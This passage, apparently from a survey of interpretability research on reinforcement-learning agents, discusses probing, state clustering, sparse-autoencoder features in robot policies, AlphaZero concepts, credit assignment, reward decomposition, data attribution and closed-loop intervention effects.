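Labelling a concept well is of little use if the agent never needed that concept. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) provided early evidence that agents discard a lot of information. They trained actor-critic agents on six Atari games, froze them, and attached a new decoder to the layer that feeds the policy and the value estimate. The decoder had to recover three properties that a computer can label without human help: whether the current reward was positive, negative or zero; which frame in a short sequence came from another moment; and which action the agent had taken between frames. The table gives the decoder's accuracy as a percentage of what a network achieved when all its layers were trained on that property.

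| Property | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Misplaced frame | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Action taken | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the frozen features lost more than 30%. A fourth task, reconstructing the picture, failed completely in three games. Results were even worse when Shelhamer and colleagues trained and tested the decoders on data from a random policy instead of the agent's own play, though they give no figures.

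The likely reason is that reward training preserves a property only if it helps the policy or the value estimate. If an enemy's colour affects neither, the network can overwrite it. The poor results on random play suggest that the features also suit the agent's current behaviour. A skilled player rarely gets into the situations that a random one does, so its training stops maintaining the features needed there. The decoders were trained on the random data, so a mismatch between their training and test states can't explain the drop.

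Shelhamer and colleagues also destroyed the agents' policy and value outputs, kept the other layers, and retrained the agents, which recovered far faster than they had first learned. So the features in the remaining layers held most of what the agents needed to play, even though those features were poor at much else.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent's late features are narrow, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning makes them narrower than a classifier's. A frozen network is at a disadvantage against one that can adapt all its layers, and a frozen image classifier would also lose accuracy on properties unrelated to its classes. Shelhamer and colleagues didn't include a frozen supervised network for comparison. They also read only the last shared layer, where irrelevant information is most likely to have disappeared.

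A failed probe of an agent is therefore ambiguous. The agent may represent the concept in a form that the probe can't read, or the concept may be irrelevant to its reward. The result may also depend on whose play produced the states the researcher used. A probe for "enemy behind me" might fail on states from random play but succeed on states from the agent's own play.

### Grouping the agent's states

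Researchers can avoid choosing concepts in advance by grouping states that the network treats alike and then looking at what each group has in common. Early studies did this by using t-SNE to map an agent's activations in two dimensions. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) criticises these maps because they change with the random seed and need a lot of manual work. The early studies also used Atari games with fixed scenes, where two states may lie close together on the map only because their pixels are nearly the same.

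Zhang and colleagues studied PPO agents in ProcGen games, whose levels vary. They added a module that maps each state to a point on a plane and assigns it to one of eight clusters, and they described the clusters in words. In Ninja, where the character jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster contains states in which the character walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated statements such as "The clips of each cluster match the given skill description". Average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

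One cluster also showed that the agent was making a mistake. The cluster seemed to mean "approach the mushroom", but the agent entered it whenever it saw the wall at the right-hand edge of the level. In one episode, the agent saw the wall but no mushroom, and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. Because the wall and mushroom usually appear together, a researcher who started with a probe for mushrooms might have found one that worked and never noticed that the agent was responding to the wall.

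However, the evidence that ordinary agents organise their states this way is weak. The clustering module was trained together with the agent, its cluster numbers were fed into the policy, and its loss function pulled states in the same cluster closer together. A t-SNE map of a plain PPO agent showed no clear clusters. The module may therefore have created much of the clustering. The raters also saw no mismatched descriptions, so we don't know how readily they would have agreed with a wrong one.

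Other researchers build unnamed concepts into the policy. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a team computes its action values from a small set of learned concepts, which a decoder ties to the agent's observations. People still have to work out what each concept means.

### Names for dictionary entries

Sparse autoencoders also find directions without using labels, but the directions are unnamed, so researchers still need labels to say what each one means. Studies from 2026 vary widely in how strictly they test the names they assign.

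The agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* sorts nine pieces into four buckets under one of two rules, without being told which. For example, a circle belongs in bucket 1 under one rule and bucket 0 under the other. The agent tends to try one rule and switch if the game rejects its move. One dictionary entry is active when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and those moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing between the two rules.

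To test the names, the study selected all entries with a precision of at least 80% for a concept and measured how many of the concept's decisions they covered. The selected entries covered 79% of decisions for the chosen shape and 100% for the chosen bucket. But when at least one of the selected entries for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. This can happen when precise entries are active on the same correct decisions but different wrong ones. For example, if five entries are all active on the same eight correct decisions, and each is also active on two wrong ones of its own, each entry has a precision of 80%, but the group is active on eight correct decisions and ten wrong ones.

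The chosen shape and bucket are also parts of the agent's action, and the autoencoder was trained to predict the agent's action scores, so its dictionary was likely to contain something about them. The study checked the dictionary's entries against labels and examples of play, but didn't change any entry to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

The next two studies examine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the studies are evidence about networks whose actions affect what they observe next, but not about reinforcement learning.

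Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, had a vision-language model write the names. They recorded 500 attempts by a policy called OpenVLA at ten household tasks and looked for dictionary entries that were most active in either failed or successful attempts. For one entry, 29 of the 30 attempts with the strongest activity were failures, spread over four tasks. The vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when an entry's activity rose. For this entry, it described the arm moving towards the handle of a moka pot without grasping it.

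Rogers and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a model that saw only the text predict in which new clips each entry would be active. The score is the probability that the model ranks an active clip above an inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions among the entries. One description, an open gripper approaching the middle moka pot, scored 0.42, far below the shuffled ones. Another scored 1.00, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.83 for the same entry, so most of that success did not depend on having the right description.

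Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used the strictest procedure. They fixed a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". They named a dictionary entry after a concept only if the concept was true in at least 90% of the cases where the entry was active, and the name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that had not been used in any part of the method. No neurons, random directions or entries from the dictionary of an untrained copy of OpenVLA qualified for a name under this rule.

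Ahmed and colleagues also held single entries at a high value while the robot moved in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the entry for "move in the +x direction" at a high value lowered the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, whereas holding random entries high gave 48%. The team attributes the reversal to how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions, because supervised probes for the same decisions were also reversed. An entry's name can therefore correctly describe when the entry is active but not how the robot will move when the entry is held high.

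These results partly conflict with earlier work by Swann and colleagues. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team found that most dictionary entries in such policies were memorised, meaning they responded to a few particular episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues blame the procedure, which averaged the activations over each whole frame and had a person name the entries. This is plausible, since averaging mixes what the network represents about different parts of the picture. But the two results are also partly compatible, because a dictionary can contain reliable entries for most concepts on a list even if the great majority of its entries are memorised.

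The fixed list also has drawbacks. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model explain each failure using only the concepts on the list, and for OpenVLA it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. They attribute this to stages of the task that their concepts don't cover. On a physical robot, where no simulator supplies labels, they had to derive the labels from the arm's joint positions, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in the camera image.

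### Concepts that people have no name for

A list made by people can't contain a concept that only the machine has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, using its search in place of labels. In a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The team assumed that AlphaZero prefers its line because of some concept, and that this concept is a direction $v$ in the network's activations. If $z_t^{+}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those of a rejected line, then

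$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

The inequality reverses for a concept that AlphaZero tends to avoid, such as losing a piece. The method compares the chosen line with several rejected ones and favors directions with few non-zero entries. To find advanced concepts, the team used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, chose different moves.

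This produces many candidate concepts, and some apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each candidate, they picked a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on these positions improved much more on the test than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

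Requiring concepts to be teachable removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then checked whether each remaining direction was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would remain after both steps.

Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and were tested again, and all four improved. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from usual human principles.

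Four players are too few to tell whether they learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts also weren't entirely unfamiliar, since grandmasters could follow the plans. The selection process made this more likely, because it would have discarded any concept too strange to teach even to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The experiment therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

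Methods that begin from human labels can miss concepts that no one has labeled. A researcher could build accurate probes for a hundred chess concepts and still miss the reason AlphaZero retreated its queen, and the probes' scores would not reveal the gap. A probe might even conceal it. If AlphaZero uses an unnamed concept that usually coincides with king safety, a probe for king safety may detect that concept and score well, and the researcher will give it the wrong name. Positions where only one of the two concepts is present would expose the error, but to choose them, the researcher has to suspect that a second concept exists.

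## How can an action be explained by rewards that come much later?

In training, AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result at the end of each game, not for individual moves such as retreating its queen. The training process therefore had to determine how much each of the many earlier moves had contributed to that result.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define temporal credit assignment as the problem of learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. They note that researchers still have not agreed on a mathematical definition of credit. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions in every state, but only its first action determines whether it will reach the reward. If the agent starts correctly and the episode lasts 100 actions, the next 99 actions all have a high action-value because the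 agent will reach the reward, although none of them affects the outcome. A researcher who used high action-value to identify the important action would therefore find 100 candidates.

### Sharing one reward among many actions

The simplest way to give credit is to reinforce every action by the discounted return $G_t$ that followed it. This is very noisy, because the return also depends on every other action in the episode and on luck. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce the noise with the critic's value estimate $V$. They start from the one-step prediction error:

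$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms are a new estimate of the return, made one step later from the reward just received and the value of the next state. The last term is the old estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes this error as a signal of positive surprise or disappointment, and gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned from such errors. If a move and a roll of the dice raise the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the error is about +0.1, even though the game is far from over.

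Generalised advantage estimation adds up these errors from the action onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The smoothing parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose their influence. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error counts, so the credit for an action depends heavily on the critic's estimate for the next state. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel because each enters one error with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. This leaves the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but doesn't depend on the critic's later estimates. Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 distorts the policy's training only if the critic is wrong, whereas a discount below 1 distorts it even if the critic is accurate. In their experiments, mostly with simulated walking robots, values of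 $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

### How a distant coin affects the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent was trained with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. In the return, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of its weight. The weight on prediction errors shrinks much faster. It is multiplied by $0.999 \times 0.95 \approx 0.949$ at each step, so it halves about every 13 steps and falls below 1% after about 88. At 1,000 steps it is roughly $2 \times 10^{-23}$.

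A distant coin therefore has almost no direct effect on the credit for an early action. It can affect that credit only through the critic, which must have learned from earlier episodes that some states tend to lead to a coin. The 100-action example shows how much the credit depends on what the critic has learned. Suppose the agent has so far chosen its first action at random, and now chooses correctly and receives a reward of 1 at the end. With the CoinRun settings, the credits are as follows.

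| Critic | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always estimates zero | 0.006 | 1 |
| Accurate | 0.45 | 0 |

The accurate critic assigns all the credit to the action that mattered, while the untrained critic assigns most of it to actions near the end that made no difference.

A partly trained critic will be wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose it starts to overestimate the value by $e$ right after an action, and the mistake lasts for $n$ steps. From the formulas above, this changes the action's credit by

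$$\gamma(1-\lambda)\, e\, \frac{1 - (\gamma\lambda)^n}{1 - \gamma\lambda}$$

The CoinRun agent once mistook a background shape for a coin, and its value estimate rose by 3 percentage points for a single step. During training, a mistake that short would have added only 0.0015 to the preceding action's credit, because the drop in the estimate one step later nearly cancels the rise. If the mistake had lasted 50 steps, it would have added 0.027, almost the full 0.03. The agent is therefore much more likely to learn something false from an error that lasts through a whole stretch of the level.

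*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors of this kind occur and do harm. The researchers studied PPO agents in six small environments and scored each record in a training batch by whether updating on it would help or hurt the agent's return. A record consists of a state, an action and the numbers computed for them, including the advantage. The most harmful records had inaccurate advantages. In MiniGrid, an agent moved away from its goal and still received positive credit. In FrozenLake, a game on a small grid, the researchers also estimated the true advantages by playing many rollouts from the same state and action, and found that a significant proportion of the harmful records had credit with the wrong sign.

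A policy may have learned an action because the critic's estimate was wrong at the time. The finished network may show no sign of this error, since later training could have corrected the estimate. To find it, researchers need saved checkpoints and training batches as well as the final weights.

### Features that matter only later

Delay also makes it hard to tell why a feature matters. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. While the tank is half full, the oxygen level may have no effect on whether the agent steers left or fires, so an attribution method applied to the current action would give an oxygen feature a score near zero. Applying the method to the value estimate might detect the feature, but would not show whether it matters for the next shot or for an event 200 steps away.

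Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, address this by splitting the value into the rewards expected at each future step. They give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure worth 4 points. With a discount of 0.95, flying down is worth 3.52 and flying up 3.26. The two numbers look similar, but the lists behind them don't:

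$$\text{down: } [0,\ 0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.86,\ 0.81] \qquad \text{up: } [0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3.26]$$

The network has one output for each entry in the list, plus one for all later rewards. Training fits the first entry to the reward the agent receives. It fits each later entry to the network's estimate for the entry before it in the next state, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next step. The outputs add up to the ordinary action-value, so the agent can choose actions as before.

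Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents this way on three Atari games. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. In one Space Invaders situation, an agent with a list of 40 steps predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the time needed to fire again. The first two predicted rewards were sharp peaks, while the later ones were spread over several steps because the agent was less certain of their timing. The team also made heat maps for individual predicted rewards. In a Breakout picture, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, but the bricks mattered more than the ball for the reward 40 steps ahead.

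The results are sensible, but the evidence for the heat maps is a few examples that match what a person would expect. The method also explains a retrained network rather than the original agent. Many different lists add up to 3.52, as the team acknowledges, so the original agent's value doesn't determine the new agent's list. The original may have estimated the total without representing the timing. Finally, 40 steps is short enough that in a long CoinRun level, the coin would fall into the remainder at the end of the list. Grouping several steps into one entry reaches further into the future but makes the timing less precise.

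Knowing when an agent expects rewards also doesn't show which of them depend on the current action. For that, one needs what Schulman and colleagues call the response function:

$$\chi(l; s, a) = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+l+1} \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R_{t+l+1} \mid s]$$

The response to action $a$ after $l$ steps is the expected reward at that step if the agent takes $a$, minus the expected reward if the policy chooses as usual. Multiplying each response by $\gamma^l$ and adding them up gives the action's advantage. In the 100-action example, the correct first action has a response of 0.5 at the last step and zero at every other step, and all later actions have zero response.

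Towers and colleagues make a similar comparison between two actions in Seaquest. Firing now brings a reward sooner than waiting does, but shortly afterwards waiting brings more reward, and then the difference disappears. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. The choice therefore has a small effect partly because the policy makes up for it. The effect would be larger with a policy that never fired again.

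### Splitting the value by type of reward

Another approach divides rewards by type instead of by time. If the reward is a sum of components $R = \sum_c R_c$, the agent can learn a separate action-value for each, and these add up to the total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a user study with a strategy game, the reward components include damage to enemies and damage to allies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers use the components to compare two actions. Compared with staying in its lane, a car that overtakes might gain 3 points for speed but lose 1 for safety and 1 for comfort. The full explanation lists all three differences. A shorter one lists just enough advantages to outweigh the disadvantages, which in this case is only speed.

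Reward decomposition explains trade-offs well, and it needn't make the agent worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that, in a highway-driving environment, agents with separate reward components learned about as well as ordinary ones. But the method requires a reward that has meaningful parts. The CoinRun agent is rewarded for only one kind of event, and AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, so splitting either reward by type would return the same single number. Even where parts exist, someone has to define them, and *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that its framework still lacks a systematic procedure for this.

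Two systems combine both kinds of split. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) estimates how much reward of each type to expect at each future step. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the reward function's code and rewrite it as separate components. This saves manual work, but the language model can only separate what the designers wrote into the reward. If a robot's reward has a term for energy use but none for keeping its arm out of the camera's view, the system can report that an action saves energy but not that it keeps the arm out of view.

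### Credit among features that occur together

All of these methods divide a value among rewards. Dividing it among the features that predict a reward is harder, because training may not determine a unique answer. If the coin and the long wall at the end of CoinRun levels always came into view at the same moment, crediting each with 1% would give the same estimates, and therefore the same advantages, as crediting the coin with 3% and the wall with −1%. More experience in such levels would not favour either version. The choice would depend on incidental details of training, such as the starting weights. A penalty on large weights would favour equal credits, since $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $3^2 + 1^2$.

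A picture of the coin without the wall would distinguish the two versions, because the estimate would rise by 1% in one and 3% in the other. But no such picture occurs in the game, so researchers have to make one by editing, and they can't be sure the network processes an edited picture normally.

Supervised models also have this problem when two inputs always occur together. Delayed reward makes it more common, because everything that regularly happens on the way to a reward also predicts it. The agent's own habits add further correlations. If an agent always slows down before a buzzsaw, low speed and a nearby saw occur together in its data, and the critic can attribute the drop in value to either. If the agent later learns to jump over saws at full speed, the two no longer occur together, and the critic may have to change how much of the drop it attributes to each.

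### Tracing an action to the agent's training

Researchers can ask which past experience taught the agent an action, instead of which future reward the action is for. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, describes how to do this when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Researchers group similar trajectories, train a new agent without each group, and check which omission changes the action. The study used a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated running robot. Three of these environments required 10, 8 and 10 extra agents, respectively.

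The answer clearly means that the agent would have acted differently without these trajectories. But it applies to agents that learn from fixed recordings, so leaving out a trajectory can't change what the agent experiences next. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so they trace actions to shorter segments.

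For agents that collect their own data, Hu and colleagues avoid retraining. They compare the direction in which a record pushes the weights with the direction that would make the chosen action more likely:

$$I_i = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i \big\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is record $i$'s contribution to the PPO objective, and the sum runs over the updates that used the record. In a driving game, they traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had received positive credit or another action had received negative credit, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern.

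These scores cover a single round of data collection and training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a clear counterfactual meaning, because a record also affects which data the agent collects afterwards. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the method over several rounds. They define a record's influence as the change in a measure $f$ of the final policy if training had gone ahead without record $z$:

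$$f\big(\theta_{\text{final}}^{-z}\big) - f\big(\theta_{\text{final}}\big)$$

In LunarLander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, some records of actions that steadied the craft looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. One-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Liu and colleagues tested their estimates by removing groups of records, retraining the agents and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 for a running one, up from 0.06 and 0.14 with a simpler method that ignores later training. A correlation of about 0.2 is still too weak to support a claim about why an agent took a particular action. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds.

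Including the effect on future data barely changed the correlations, but with only two rounds, a record had only one chance to affect later data. The result is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop matters little. The theoretical argument assumes a learning rate that falls from round to round, and it doesn't establish when the effect on future data becomes dominant.

Both teams also used their scores to filter out harmful records. With this filtering, Liu and colleagues matched ordinary PPO using about 43% fewer rollouts on average. But explaining one action requires finding the right few records, while filtering can succeed with a rough ranking of thousands.

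### Decisions kept in memory

Sometimes the cause of an action lies earlier in the same episode. In a T-maze, a signal at the start shows whether the reward is to the left or the right of a distant junction. The junction looks the same in both cases, so a heat map of the current picture can't explain the turn. The agent needs a memory. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, who use T-mazes among their tests, state what a good memory $m_t$ must achieve:

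$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid m_t] = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid m_t, h_t]$$

Once the agent has $m_t$, the full history $h_t$ adds nothing to its prediction of the return. But this condition doesn't determine what the memory contains. The agent could store the signal and decide at the junction, or decide immediately and store "turn left". A probe would succeed equally well in both cases, because the signal and the decision always match. Researchers could tell these cases apart by training the agent with a second signal, halfway down the corridor, that sometimes reverses the rule.

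The rule for updating the memory can also be complicated. Schlegel and colleagues compare networks that add the last action to the memory's input with networks that have a separate set of weights for each action. For an Atari-sized network with 18 actions, they give about 2 million weights for the first design and 38 million for the second. In the second design, a researcher has 18 update rules to explain, and the same observation can change the memory differently after each action.

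Memory can even hold the results of learning. Botvinick and colleagues describe recurrent agents trained on many related choice tasks with different reward probabilities. After training, the agents could adapt to a new task of this kind through changes in their activations alone, with their weights fixed. An explanation of such an agent's choice has to include the rewards it received earlier in the episode, as well as those from training.

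Researchers have had some success reading memory. Botvinick and colleagues report that Song and colleagues found units in a recurrent agent that resembled neurons recorded in monkeys choosing between juices, including neurons that tracked the value of an option. That evidence is correlational, whereas the Sokoban studies showed that changing or erasing the stored plan changed what the agent did. However, their maps of the board made the plan unusually easy to find. In a T-maze, the corresponding test would copy the memory from a run with a "left" signal into a run with a "right" signal, just before the junction. If the agent then turned left, its memory would explain the turn, but the test wouldn't show whether it had stored the signal or the decision.

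## What happens when one intervenes on an agent that keeps acting?

Suppose the copied memory makes the agent in the T-maze turn left instead of right. The agent then walks down a different corridor and sees different things, so a researcher can no longer compare the runs with and without the copied memory step by step. A classifier's inputs stay fixed, so a researcher can add up an intervention's effects over the whole test set.

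### One decision or a whole run

There are two ways to measure what an intervention does to an agent. Researchers can hold the state fixed and look at one decision, or they can let the agent play on and look at the return of the whole rollout. Let $\pi$ be the intact policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the intervention in place. The effect on one decision in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = \sum_a \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

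The effect of intervening on a single decision is the change in expected return when the intact agent acts from then on. The total effect is the change when the intervention stays in place throughout the episode. It equals $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, where $J$ is the expected return of an episode, $\pi$ is the intact agent's policy, and $\pi'$ is its policy under the intervention.

The two effects can have opposite signs. For example, an overcautious agent might face a fork where the long path earns 6 points and the short path earns 10, or 0 if the agent falls into a pit along the way. The intact agent always takes the long path, but if it were placed on the short path, it would clear the pit 90% of the time and average 9 points. If a researcher switches off a neuron that responds to pits, the agent takes the short path, doesn't jump, and scores 0.

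At the fork, the effect on one decision is $9 - 6 = +3$, because in this measure the intact agent then takes over and jumps. The total effect is $0 - 6 = -6$. The intact agent never goes near a pit, so states recorded from it contain no pits, and a researcher who tested the neuron only on those states would conclude that it hurts the agent's performance.

A simple identity connects the two measures. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use it in a proof about agents that learn by imitation. Without discounting, it is

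$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi'}\big[\Delta(s_t)\big]$$

So the total effect is the sum of the effects on single decisions, provided one uses the states that the changed agent visits. In the example, these states are the fork (+3) and the edge of the pit ($0 - 9 = -9$), which add up to −6. Tests on single decisions are still useful, but a researcher who runs them only on the intact agent's states may miss the states that matter most.

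A researcher may want to know how changing one action would have affected the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated case in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The paper estimates an 82% probability that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Some of this benefit would have come from the change in the patient's condition, and some from the different choices that the clinician and the AI would then have made.

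To separate these effects, the team calculated what would have happened if the clinician and the AI had made those different later choices but the clinician had not overruled the AI at step 10. The later choices alone raised the probability of success by about 0.37, or 45.6% of the total effect. The team attributes the other 54.4% to the changed action's influence on the patient's state.

One can also change the action at step 10 and hold all later actions at their recorded values. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the effect measured this way and the effect of the later choices don't always add up to the total effect. One reason could be that a later drug works differently on a patient who has already improved.

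The calculation also needs an assumption about chance. Two models can give the same probabilities for everything observable but different answers about what would have happened to this particular patient. Researchers who study a game agent can reduce this problem by replaying a run with the same random seed. But if the changed action alters the order in which the game draws its random numbers, the chance events in the two runs will also differ.

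Measuring only the return of whole episodes can miss an intervention's effect, because the closed loop can hide it. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three simple control tasks, then silenced blocks of neurons and measured the return. When the agent only had to keep a pole balanced on a cart, silencing 120 of the 400 neurons in the first layer did not change the return, whichever block they chose. In the two tasks where the agent first had to swing up a pole or pendulum, silencing some blocks even raised the return.

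Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network has spare or redundant neurons, and that some neurons compete with each other. Feedback could also explain an unchanged return. If the damage makes one push too weak, the pole leans a little further and the agent pushes again. We can't tell these explanations apart from the return alone, but we could by comparing the actions of the intact and damaged networks in the same fixed states. Identical actions would mean the silenced neurons made no difference to the pushes, while different actions would mean later pushes made up for the damage. Success rates, such as those from the erasure tests on the Sokoban agent, have the same limitation as the return.

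### How small differences grow

An explanation of an agent is often a simpler substitute for it, such as a decision tree, a distilled copy, or the same network running on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Suppose a substitute chooses the same action as the agent in 99% of decisions and its disagreements are independent of each other. The probability that it departs from the agent's path at least once in a 200-step episode is

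$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

If a substitute agrees with the agent on 99% of decisions, and its disagreements are independent, half of all episodes contain a disagreement by step 69. With 99.9% agreement, 18% of 200-step episodes still contain one. Reducing this to 5% would require the substitute to disagree with the agent only about once in 3,900 decisions.

In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in difficult states, so fewer episodes would contain one than this calculation suggests. Many disagreements are also harmless. For example, a paddle that moves too early can often move back. But on a website, one different click can lead to different pages for the rest of the run.

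Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, argue that an explanation of one decision is less informative for an agent than for a supervised model, because replacing a policy changes which states the agent encounters. They instead train a readable policy by reinforcement learning from the start, so that it can adapt to its own limitations. Their policies compare the current state with a few example states, each paired with an action. A simulated ant learned to walk using a policy with as few as ten example states. This approach avoids the mismatch between an agent and a readable substitute trained to imitate it, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to understand an existing network.

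Researchers on imitation learning worked out how much harm such a mismatch can do. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the limit on the harm grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Then the total cost $C$ satisfies

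$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Along the expert's path, the copy makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average, so the probability that it leaves the path is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once it has left, it can lose at most 1 on each of at most $T$ steps, so its expected extra loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.01%, this bound is 4 for an episode of 200 steps and 16 for one of 400. If the inputs were fixed, as they are for a classifier, the expected number of mistakes would only double, from 0.02 to 0.04.

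This bound is a worst case. With an error rate of 1%, it is 400 for 200 steps, which is more than any policy could lose. Large losses are still possible, though. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each element of a sequence from the one before. A program with a 1% error rate makes two mistakes in 200 steps on average if it is always given the correct previous element. If it has to rely on its own previous predictions, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 76 mistakes.

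The cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the copy's error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the episode is. With $u = 3$, an error rate of 1% and 200 steps, the extra cost is at most 6. In Sokoban, where some pushes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

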